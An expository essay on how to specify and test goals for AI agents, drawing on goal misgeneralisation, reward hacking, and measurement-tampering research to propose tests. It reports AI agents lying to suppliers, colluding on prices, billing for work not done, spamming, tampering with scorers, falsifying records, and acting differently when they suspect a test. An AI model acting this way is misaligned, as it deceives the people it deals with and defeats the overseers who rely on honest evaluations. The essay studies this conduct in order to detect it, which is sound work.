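Wright and Sparks object to relying on people's preferences at all, since what people want is not always good. They propose that machines consider which goals there is good reason to pursue. Such an assistant might refuse Alice fast food no matter which of her preferences counted. But its designer would have to specify what makes a reason good, which is at least as hard as specifying what makes a person healthy.

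## Giving the goal in ordinary language

Designers of current agents usually write the goal as a sentence and give it to a language model, rather than writing a utility function, a list of candidate goals or a theory of good reasons. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) describes the typical agent as a large general model with added software for reasoning, memory and tool use. When someone tells such an agent to improve their health, it interprets the request, makes a plan and carries out a step. It then checks the result, such as a screen, a log file or a camera image, to judge how the plan is going.

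Agents of this kind can already do a lot of office work through an ordinary screen. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a set of computer tasks, at roughly 40 minutes per task. The company's previous model scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes.

### What the words settle

Stating a goal in ordinary language replaces much of what earlier designers had to write by hand. A current language model can infer that a dog's steps don't count as its owner's exercise, and that a person who wants to get fitter probably also wants to keep the dog, so nobody has to list these things or cap the number of steps.

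But an agent can understand a goal without acting on it. Anthropic trains its Claude models on a written set of principles, which it calls a constitution. It includes a plainly worded request to behave consistently "whether or not you think you're being tested or observed" (quoted in cheema, 2026, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*). Yet in one test, Claude Fable 5.2 took an illegitimate shortcut in 34% of runs, compared with 7% when the prompt mentioned that the test measured behaviour (peralice, 2026, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*). Peralice calls the work tentative, but the gap is hard to explain as a failure to understand English.

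The agent also has to find out whether it has succeeded, and understanding the goal's wording doesn't help much with that. A health assistant may understand "healthy" as well as any doctor and still take a cheerful message from the user as proof that the plan worked.

### Turning a sentence into a reward

An agent that only follows instructions needs no reward while it works. Its policy takes the instruction as an additional input, and its training determines how it responds. But to train the agent further, a designer needs a reward for any instruction somebody might type. *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, lists several ways to get one.

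The cheapest is to compare the sentence with a picture. One network turns the camera image o into a list of numbers f(o), and another turns the goal sentence l into a list g(l) of the same length. Training on captioned images makes the two lists point in similar directions when the caption fits. The reward is then the cosine of the angle between them:

r(o, l) = f(o) · g(l) / ( |f(o)| |g(l)| )

This gives a reward for "a strawberry on a plate" without any examples of strawberries on plates. It also gives nearly the same reward for a good photograph of that scene, since the formula uses only the image.

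A second method is to show a video of the attempt to a model that handles both images and text, and ask it whether the agent did what the sentence describes. In Google DeepMind's version, Gemini scores each video from 0 to 100 using a written rubric, which covers whether the agent completed the task and avoided unnecessary actions. A score of 50 or more counts as success. The researchers adjusted the rubric until the scores agreed with people's preferences between pairs of videos. The score therefore approximates what a human viewer would conclude, which is also what the human simulator in the diamond vault example reports.

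The third method has a language model write the reward as a computer program. Typically, the model receives the sentence and a list of variables the program may read, and writes a function that computes a reward from them. The designer trains an agent on this function, returns the results to the model, and asks for a better version. People can read the code, which is an advantage over a neural network's score. In a simulator, the variables can include the exact position of every object. For the health assistant, they would be sleep, steps and pulse, as in the formula that rewarded the dog's walk, and better code could not make up for a missing sensor.

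Translating a goal into code can also lose its meaning. In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) survey attempts to translate ordinary language into formal languages, including one that planning programs use to describe problems and goals. On one benchmark, between 24.8% and 34.2% of the language models' translations into that language kept the original meaning. Most translations were valid code, so a planning program could accept a mistranslation and plan for something else. They rate the evidence for most of the survey's main claims as very uncertain, and planning goals aren't quite the same as reward functions. Still, a designer should have somebody check the code against the original sentence before training anything on it.

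### An agent that takes instructions in games

SIMA 2 is the best-documented agent that pursues goals given in ordinary language in open 3D worlds. It sees the same picture as a human player and acts through a keyboard and mouse, with no access to the game's internal state. Its core is a small Gemini model that the SIMA Team trained further, mostly on recordings of people playing. The team then used reinforcement learning to train it on tasks, each with a starting point, an instruction and a function that checks the result.

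The Gemini core lets the agent follow a wider range of instructions. It heads for the red house when told to go to the one coloured like a ripe tomato. It follows instructions in French and Mandarin, although all its training in games used English, and it interprets a picture of an axe next to a tree as a request to chop down a tree.

Understanding accounts for only part of SIMA 2's performance. Without the extra training, the same small Gemini model succeeded on 3.2% of tasks and the larger Gemini Pro on 7.0%. SIMA 2 completed about 65%, compared with 31% for its predecessor, according to Particle.news' *DeepMind Unveils SIMA 2*. The extra training also reduced some general ability, lowering scores on mathematics tests by 15% and on science tests by 20% relative to the original model.

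The researchers tested SIMA 2 in two games it had never played. In Minecraft, it completed tasks of 26 out of 50 types, compared with two for its predecessor. In ASKA, a game about building a Viking village, its success rate was more than 10 percentage points higher than its predecessor's. The tasks were also hard for people new to these games, who succeeded on their first attempts at about 19% of a sample of the Minecraft tasks and 32% of a sample of the ASKA tasks.

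Commercial games don't reveal their internal state, so the researchers detected success with programs that look for certain words on the screen. An agent could trigger these by briefly opening the right menu on its way to something else, so the researchers required the words to stay on screen for several seconds and, in some tasks, limited how much the agent could do after finishing. Where no program would work, five people watched each video and judged whether the agent had succeeded.

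SIMA 2 can also practise alone. One Gemini model proposes tasks, the agent attempts them, a second Gemini model scores the videos, and the agent trains on the scored attempts. On a fixed set of ASKA tasks, the original agent succeeded on fewer than a quarter. After several rounds, it passed the threshold on all of them, and its average score exceeded that of experienced human players. The comparison with humans is weaker evidence because the same model gave both the rewards and the final scores, so the agent may partly have learned to do what that model scores highly. A test with human guidance gives better evidence of improvement. When people guided an agent that had trained alone in ASKA, it got much further through the game than before and built a shelter within an hour.

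SIMA 2 struggles with long tasks that require it to verify its own goals, and its memory is short. In August 2026, *From Atari to EVE Online* (Moufarek and Bolton, 2026) still presented it as Google DeepMind's current agent of this type. The company intends to study planning over weeks, months and years in an offline copy of EVE Online, a space game with a player-run economy.

Success in games may not transfer to robots. In NYU Tandon's *Google DeepMind is using Gemini to train agents inside Goat Simulator 3*, Julian Togelius, who studies AI and games, called SIMA 2 an interesting result and said that the real world is "both harder and easier than video games". In Butter-Bench, language models direct a robot through simple household jobs, such as passing the butter. People completed 95% of the jobs and the best model 40%, according to *evaluating long horizon agent performance* (2026). Some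 models turned the robot in circles until they lost track of where it was. These figures date from April 2026 or earlier, and newer models may do better.

### A simulated year in business

The main tests of broad goals use money, because nobody can read a person's health off a screen. In Vending-Bench 2, by the AI testing company Andon Labs, a language model runs a simulated vending machine in San Francisco for a year. It starts with $500, finds suppliers by searching the internet, orders by email, sets prices and pays $2 a day for the location. Some suppliers cheat, others go out of business, and customers demand refunds. A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. In the instructions, printed in *Vending-Bench 2*, Andon Labs tells the model that it will be judged "solely on your bank account balance" at the end.

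The table gives results from that page and from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), which also describes how the models behaved.

| Model | Average final balance | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers, kept goods it hadn't paid for, sold stock it had promised to withdraw |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined a price cartel in all six games against other models |
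| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers and refused refunds, but rejected collusion about thirty times |

Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* reports Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could earn $63,000. Even the best balance is about a quarter of that.

Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was available to the model at the time, or if the model's reasoning shows that it made the number up. By this test, Claude Opus 5.5 lied when it multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged the lower amounts. In another run, it paid $1.35 for a soda but told a competing supplier that it paid $1.00, and the competitor matched the false price. Agreements between models were also unreliable. Vending Times' *AI models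 collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that in an earlier contest, GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price to its rivals and soon sold below it.

Every model received the same sentence, yet they behaved differently, so their training rather than the sentence must have determined whether they lied. This counts against defending the lies as obedience, even though the instructions mention only the balance and a false quote raises it. Most people who heard the same instructions from an employer would assume that honesty still applied. The model with the highest balance never lied, so lying wasn't necessary for a high score either.

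The results may exaggerate what the models would do to real suppliers, because some models suspect that the suppliers are simulated. Claude Fable 5.2 even recalled the research paper that introduced the benchmark, and it wasn't simply pursuing the balance. It took a supplier's bankruptcy for a trap and customers' complaints for exam questions, according to *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. It ordered in quantities too small for wholesale prices and came 12th.

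### Real shops and real customers

In a 2025 experiment called Project Vend, Anthropic put a modified Claude, named Claudius, in charge of a small shop in its San Francisco office. The shop lost money in the first phase. Employees talked Claudius into selling tungsten cubes well below cost, and at one point it claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer. For the second phase, Anthropic and Andon Labs upgraded the model and made other changes. *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes seven real vending machines that Andon Labs had installed in the offices of AI companies by that month, with agents choosing the stock, prices and suppliers. Andon Labs based the cheating suppliers and late deliveries in Vending-Bench 2 on what it learned from such machines.

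Claudius gave in to customers and lost profit, while the later models in the simulation pursued profit at the expense of suppliers and customers. A human shopkeeper would have understood the instructions in both cases. A designer could add "don't sell at a loss" for Claudius and "don't lie" for the later models, but only after seeing each failure.

Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes an experiment with fewer instructions. Seven models each received $300, a computer, 72 hours and the goal "make as much money as possible". None earned anything. After its email providers blocked Qwen 3.8 for sending too much email, it billed strangers more than $12,000 for work it hadn't done. The experimenters cancelled all the invoices. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 job seekers' addresses from an online forum and sent them spam. Almost every model chose to spend most of its time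 in sleep mode, and one slept for over 40 hours straight.

Andon Labs ran a more restrictive version in late 2026. Three models each started five real businesses, with $1,000 for each business. The rules, as given by Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, forbade unsolicited messages and required easy refunds, delivery within 24 hours and a product that customers couldn't get by asking a chatbot. All 15 businesses lost money. The figures in Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* give these averages:

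| Model | Sales by all five businesses | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 |

GPT-6.2 Astra came first because it spent the least, and an agent that did nothing would have beaten it. New businesses normally spend money before they make any, so 77 hours is too short for profit to measure what the experimenters presumably cared about. The models understood the plain-English instruction, but someone still had to choose the deadline, and this one made doing nothing the best strategy.

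### Goals over a long run

An agent given its goal as a sentence must keep acting on it through thousands of later messages. Goal drift is a gradual change in what the agent pursues over such a run. *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025), the original version of the vending test, tested for something close to this. Each run used more than 20 million tokens (pieces of words). Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs that went off course. Models forgot orders, misread delivery dates, or fell into long digressions and rarely recovered.

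Petersson found no clear link between the failures and when the model's context window (the amount of text it can take in at once) filled up, so the failures don't seem to come from instructions dropping out of it. Later models are much steadier. The best ones in Andon Labs' second version use their tools at a constant rate all year and show no decline.

An agent can keep working steadily after its goal has changed, and its final balance doesn't show whether it changed its goal or is just bad at business. A cleaner test would give the agent the same choice early and late in the run, such as whether to report a supplier's mistake in its favour. If it reported the mistake on day 10 and hid it on day 300, with nothing else different, its goal would have drifted.

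One way this could happen is through the notes that agents keep for themselves. Grok 4.7 wrote in its notes, as a policy, that it should hide duplicate shipments from suppliers. What may have begun as a response to one delivery became a standing instruction for every later one. This resembles Wang's goal alienation, in which a derived goal persists after the reason for it is gone, except that here a person can find the derived goal by reading the notes.

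### Does language solve the problem?

Many language model researchers think the old worry about machines taking instructions too literally has largely gone away. Someone who asks a current model for help making paperclips gets ordinary help, not a plan to turn the Earth into a factory. If models keep improving and lose their remaining oddities, a designer might only have to give the instruction "act in my long-term best interest."

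Steven Byrnes describes and opposes this view in *Foom & Doom 2* (2025). He agrees that it is roughly right about the language models of the time, and he finds it implausible that their good behaviour was just pretence. But he argues that this behaviour has a particular source, which future agents may lack.

That source, as in his critique of Silver and Sutton, is human writing, which a language model learns to predict during pretraining and then imitates. Watching people gives a reinforcement learning agent only information. If it sees a man queue for ice cream, it learns that queuing leads to ice cream, but has no reason to queue unless it already wants some. Similarly, it could learn exactly what people mean by "improve my health" and treat this as one more fact about them. Its goals would come from its reward function, which somebody has written in a programming language and which rewards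 whatever the code happens to reward.

Byrnes uses an invented example to illustrate how much of current models' ability comes from imitation. In it, a model's chance of producing a certain difficult proof is 10⁻⁵⁰ before training, 0.1% after pretraining, 1% after training on human ratings, and 30% after reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. On a logarithmic scale, pretraining supplies 95% of the improvement. This is a fair point about ability, but it is less reassuring about goals, because the remaining 5% is a 300-fold increase, easily enough to make a model prefer one of two habits that pretraining left equally likely.

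Byrnes has a similar worry. Human raters favour good behaviour, but they can't tell whether a model will keep behaving well when it could gain by behaving badly. Reinforcement learning on checkable problems, which developers are doing more of, then selects for success by any means. The lies in Vending-Bench fit this account but don't establish it, since the models could also have learned dishonest bargaining from human writing.

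#### Can the reward itself be in words?

The natural reply is that reward functions no longer have to be code in the old sense. SIMA 2's reward comes from a model that reads the goal as a sentence, and developers already train chatbots on scores from models that have learned what people approve of. Byrnes answers that these scores are safe only because the training uses them gently. In the usual method, the trained model π maximises

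E[ r(y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here r(y) is the score for output y, π₀ is the model before this stage of training, and KL is the divergence that de Blanc used to compare world models. The penalty, with strength β, discourages π from moving far from π₀. The best π gives each output a probability proportional to π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β).

Suppose a flaw in the scorer gives a bizarre output a score 1 higher than any sensible one, but π₀ would produce that output only once in a trillion attempts. With β = 0.1, training multiplies its odds by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, so it is still rarer than one in 40 million. With the same scorer and β = 0.02, the factor is e⁵⁰, and the trained model produces that output almost every time.

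In an imaginary dialogue by Byrnes, a language-model researcher points out that pushing too hard is harmless, because the model starts printing "bean bean bean" and everyone can see that it is broken. Byrnes replies that this reflects the weakness of present reinforcement learning. An algorithm strong enough to build a capable agent from scratch would produce one that intelligently exploits the scorer's mistakes. A gentle push wouldn't be an option either, because the agent would have no pretrained behaviour to stay close to. He adds that any scorer of this kind leaves it ambiguous whether the agent should avoid doing bad things or avoid getting caught.

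There is some evidence that learned scores become unreliable under heavy optimization. When DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by large-scale reinforcement learning, it based the reward on fixed rules because it had found that a model might learn to exploit a learned scorer. SIMA 2 is weak evidence either way. Its reward, which was described in words, worked, but most of its training data came from human players, so it began with human habits and needed only moderate improvement. A real test would use a reward described in words to train an agent that had never imitated anyone. David Silver's company may eventually run one.

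So both sides can be right about different agents. If the designer builds the health assistant on a language model and trains it lightly, a plain sentence is probably the best statement of the goal, combined with checks on how the assistant judges success. The more its abilities come from trial and error, the less the designer can rely on the sentence. Byrnes expects that a good reward for an agent trained mostly by trial and error will be readable code, and he guesses that the human genome builds in compassion and respect for norms with the equivalent of a few dozen to a few hundred lines. Such code would make the agent care about people, without defining health, and the user could then tell it in words what they wanted.

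## Testing which goal the agent has

Whether a designer writes the goal as code or as a sentence, training may leave the agent with a different goal, and a good training score doesn't show which goal it has. The intended reward and its measure may agree on every history that comes up in training, as with Cohen's box and camera, and every policy then earns the same reward from both. For example, if the health assistant's users always wore the band properly in training, the assistant earned the same reward for slowing their pulse as for slowing their recorded pulse.

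### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known demonstration uses CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player starts at the left of each level and must get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, then tested it with the coin in random places. The agent still dodged enemies competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

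This is goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent competently pursues, in new situations, a different goal that fitted the training situations equally well. It differs from specification gaming because the reward function was correct and the agent scored badly on it. To distinguish it from incompetence, Langosco and colleagues compare how probable the agent's path is if it is heading for some goal with how probable the path is if the agent is following a fixed rule. In a small grid, one agent went to where its target had been during training, and the method gave a 99.99% chance that it had a goal. The method gave only a 7% chance for another agent, which had memorised a route and got stuck when it started elsewhere.

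A designer can know that an agent has the wrong goal without knowing which goal it has. The CoinRun agent might have been trying to move right, or to reach the wall behind the coin. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the agent went through it and kept moving right all 114 times it got there. Yet the part of the network that estimates future reward gave its highest values just before the wall, and the presence of a coin didn't noticeably change those values. A designer who inferred the goal from them would have wrongly concluded that the agent was trying to reach the wall.

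More varied training helps. Putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level learned to collect them anywhere. *CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent that learned to go for the coin by practising on the new levels without any reward. But the first two remedies depend on someone already knowing that the coin had to be separated from the end of the level. If the goal were health, the designer would have to think of everything that usually accompanies health in training, including normal readings, cheerful messages and renewed subscriptions.

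It is hard to guess which of these goals an agent will pursue. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so it was mostly following colour. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to seek coloured shapes and tested each on 276 pairs of objects. Shape usually mattered more than colour. The agents' preferences were fairly orderly, and a single score for each object predicted which of two objects an agent would choose more often in about 90% of new pairs.

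Brown and Young also found that goals from a first stage of training persisted after a second stage with a different goal, and that reversing the order of the stages could change the result significantly. So a designer who turns an existing model into a health assistant should also test for whatever its earlier training rewarded.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* proves that no training method that gives feedback only on behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent, even if all the feedback is correct. The theorem still allows a method that very probably works. A designer can improve the odds by training and testing the agent in situations where the candidate goals require different actions.

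### Yudkowsky's toy test

The page on causal goal concepts also sets researchers a target. Yudkowsky asks for a program that

1. has a causal model of its environment;
2. can learn concepts at any level of that model, including raw sense data;
3. can learn a goal concept and pursue it;
4. could fool its own senses or make fake versions of objects;
5. demonstrably pursues the real thing even though it could fake it.

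The list requires that the agent be able to form the concept "image of a strawberry" and to produce such an image, because an agent lacking either ability would trivially avoid faking.

No published system clearly meets all five conditions. The CoinRun agents learned their goals, but they couldn't fake a coin. Hibbard's agent in the Boolean world learned a causal model and left its delusion box off, but it received its goal as a description instead of learning it. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) models an agent that has to learn a utility function from a reward that its own actions may corrupt, but the model starts from a given set of environment states, so the agent doesn't have to form concepts from sense data. *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of agents like AIXI, includes a tile that shows how a reward-seeker fails by letting the agent replace every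 reward with a number of about 10¹⁶.

Current language-model agents probably come closest. They can tell a strawberry from a photograph of one. They can often alter the records of their own success, but many leave those records alone in most runs. However, their goals usually come from sentences rather than labelled examples, and even the best agents cheat occasionally. An agent may also leave the records alone only because its training penalised tampering, whatever its goal is. An experimenter could rule this out by giving the agent a chance to fake success in a way that its training never covered.

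### Five tests for a finished agent

The toy test shows whether a method can work at all. A designer with a finished agent still has to find out which goal that agent has, and can do so by changing the conditions in five ways. The table applies them to the health assistant.

| Test | Pass | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| Separate the measure from the outcome: compare the band's readings with clinic tests that the assistant never sees | Both improve | The readings improve and the clinic's results don't |
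| Offer a way to fake the input: give the assistant a setting that edits the recorded pulse | It leaves the setting alone or reports it | It lowers the recorded pulse |
| Remove a sensor: freeze the pulse reading at 60 and let the assistant find out | It uses other evidence and asks for a repair | It goes on treating the reading as proof of health |
| Change the setting: give it users unlike those in training, such as people who use wheelchairs | Its advice still helps, or it admits that it is unsure | It skilfully pursues something else, such as a higher step count |
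| Lengthen the run: present the same choice on day 10 and day 300 | It makes the same choice | It hides a problem that it would have reported earlier |

The most basic of these tests separates the measure from the outcome. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) gave language models small grid games, each with a visible reward and a hidden score for what the designer wanted. In one, the agent waters tomatoes but can also make dry tomatoes look watered. GPT-5-mini earned 13.3 in visible reward but only 3.4 on the hidden score, out of about 15.

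The prompts didn't mention the goal, so this result doesn't show that the model would disregard an instruction. In a boat-race game, telling a Qwen3 model to complete laps raised its hidden score from −9 to 22, but the maximum was about 45. Training smaller models on the visible reward widened the gap. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability* (2026) concludes that any action that can raise the score is in effect part of the task.

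A designer who offers the agent a way to fake its input has to check that the agent understands the offer. In another grid game, a different Qwen3 model got an excellent hidden score for not resisting being switched off, but its written reasoning showed that it had mistaken the shutdown tile for an object to collect. The designer of the health assistant could first ask it openly to change the recorded pulse in a practice account. If it can't, leaving the recorded pulse alone in a later test doesn't show which goal it has.

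*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* gives an example relevant to removing a sensor. An AI answers questions about the weather from a station's report, but the station's wind gauge jams and always shows no wind. Suppose training checked the AI's answers against a second station, so that only the real weather counted. A capable agent that learns about the jam will estimate the wind from its other measurements, while an agent whose goal is to agree with the report will keep answering "no wind". Both might give that answer if neither knew about the jam, so the test works only when the agent can find out that something is wrong.

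A new setting can also include decoys. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes an agent that always succeeded when it needed a key to open a door on the way to its goal. But useless objects that looked like goals also influenced its behaviour. The suggested explanation is that the model associates keys with progress in games and doesn't always ignore that association when doing its assigned task.

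Longer runs should include contact with other agents. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, where cheating meant passing an automated check without properly doing the task. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated too. When they then got a new problem with no teammates' work to look at, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of agents that had seen no earlier work. A tester who gives every agent a blank memory would miss this effect.

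### When nobody can see the outcome

Sometimes the designer has no equivalent of the clinic's tests, only measurements that the agent might have tampered with. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) introduces four datasets for testing whether a model's own knowledge can expose the tampering. Each example has several measurements, which are all correct in the trusted examples. In the other examples, the measurements may all indicate success when the outcome was a failure, and the detection method gets no labels identifying these cases. A method's score is the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen real success above a randomly chosen fake one, so guessing scores 0.5.

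One dataset turns the diamond in the vault into short computer programs. In each program, a protector and a robber act on a list that starts with a diamond in it, and three measurements check the list's shine, hardness and printed description. One method for detecting tampering uses failed attempts. If the shine indicates a diamond but the hardness doesn't, something has probably interfered with a measurement. The researchers trained a probe to recognise these inconsistent cases from the network's activations, then applied it to cases where all the measurements agreed.

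On the diamond programs, four methods beat the simple baselines, although the paper's text and summary table differ on how close they came to a probe trained on the true answers. The probe for inconsistencies also beat the baselines on stories about an AI that has to make a profit and may deceive its auditor. None of the new methods improved on the baselines in the most realistic task, judging whether a program that passes its tests is correct, but the models could barely predict the measurements in that task.

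This gives the health assistant's designer a reason to use several measurements that are hard to fake all at once. A clumsy attempt to fake good health would then leave some of them inconsistent with each other.

### How often current agents cheat

The widest current comparison is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. It measures the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, meeting a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one case, an agent asked to free up shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using, and filed no report.

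| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

(The Claude and Grok figures come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).)

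The differences are too large to be chance, and they show that developers can reduce cheating a great deal. But an average can hide frequent cheating in a single scenario. A model that cheated in 20% of runs in one scenario and never in the other 24 would also average 0.8%. That would be a poor result for a product whose users faced that scenario every day.

The rate also depends heavily on the test. Claude Fable 5.2 took illegitimate shortcuts in 34% of runs in the experiment described in the previous section, against 4.1% here. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 security tasks. The models passed in 41.5% of runs but in only 26.1% without cheating, so 37.1% of the successful runs involved cheating. An earlier audit of successful runs on the same benchmark had found cheating in 3.4%. Closer inspection may explain only part of the increase, because the models were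 different. The strictest instructions against cheating cut the rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more when told not to.

In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, Britain's AI Security Institute reports attempted cheating in every model it checked. The institute treats its measured rates as lower bounds because the program that reviews the transcripts may miss cases. More capable models didn't consistently cheat more or less, which suggests that the details of training matter more than ability. When asked, the models often failed to acknowledge what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time.

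Some of this behaviour looks like pursuit of the score itself. In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents joined an attack on another company's systems during a security test. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the agents seemed to be mainly trying to understand how the scorer worked, and only secondarily to get the answers. They also looked for ways to falsify records of their work, because they wrongly believed the scorer would check how they had reached their results. An agent that cared about the task would have had little reason to study the scorer so closely.

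Training can produce this tendency. *Training a misaligned reward seeker* describes a large Claude model that Anthropic's researchers deliberately trained in many environments that rewarded cheating. The model learned to cheat in them, and InternetUA reports that the cheating generalised to more serious misbehaviour. Cheating on trivial tasks is therefore worth investigating even when it does no harm.

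### What a clean record proves

Suppose the health assistant completes 300 independent test runs without a failure. If its true failure rate were 1%, the chance of this would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. After n clean runs, the upper limit is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

An assistant that fails 0.5% of the time would have a 22% chance of passing all 300 runs, and would then fail about 5,000 times in a million conversations. To lower the limit on the failure rate to one in a million, the tester would need about three million clean runs.

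The calculation assumes that the runs are independent. If the 300 runs are 25 scenarios repeated 12 times each, and the assistant always behaves the same way in a given scenario, the tester has only 25 separate observations, and the limit rises to about 11%. Runs also aren't independent when agents can see each other's work. In Vaid's networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

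Missed failures weaken the result too. If the reviewers catch only half of all failures, a limit of 1% on detected failures means a limit of 2% on all failures. Retraining the assistant after each failed test and running the whole test again also weakens the result, because each attempt is another chance to pass by luck. If retraining never improves a true failure rate of 1%, each attempt has a 5% chance of passing, and the chance of at least one pass in 20 attempts is nearly two in three. The designer can avoid this by keeping some scenarios for a single final test.

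The limit also applies only to situations like those tested. The CoinRun agent could have completed 300 levels with the coin at the end without showing how it would behave with the coin in the middle.

### Agents that recognise a test

An agent that can tell tests from real use may behave differently in each, in which case passing every test shows only how it behaves in tests. Suppose the assistant never misbehaves when it recognises a test, misbehaves 10% of the time otherwise, and recognises 99% of tests. It then misbehaves in 0.1% of test runs, so it has a 74% chance of passing 300 runs in a row. With real users, it misbehaves 10% of the time, provided it doesn't mistake real use for a test.

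Current models can recognise some tests, but a tester can't assume that this always makes them look better than they are. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) recounts how Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes cheated by working out which benchmark it was taking and then finding the answers online. Claude Fable 5.2, by contrast, cheated much less when told in its prompt that the test measured behaviour.

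A tester can run the same scenario with and without a hint that it is a test. If the agent behaves very differently, as Fable did, its conduct depends on what it believes about its situation. A small difference is less informative, because the agent may have recognised the test both times. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data. This prevents a model from memorising them, but the model can still notice that a situation looks artificial. Testers also cannot rely on reading the agent's reasoning, because AISI found that models often cheated without mentioning it there.

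Scenarios taken from real conversations should be harder for the agent to recognise as tests. A designer could replay a user's past month to the health assistant with one reading altered and see what it recommends. But a replay can't show how the user would have responded to new advice, so the designer also has to monitor the assistant in ordinary use. Any failure found that way will already have affected somebody.
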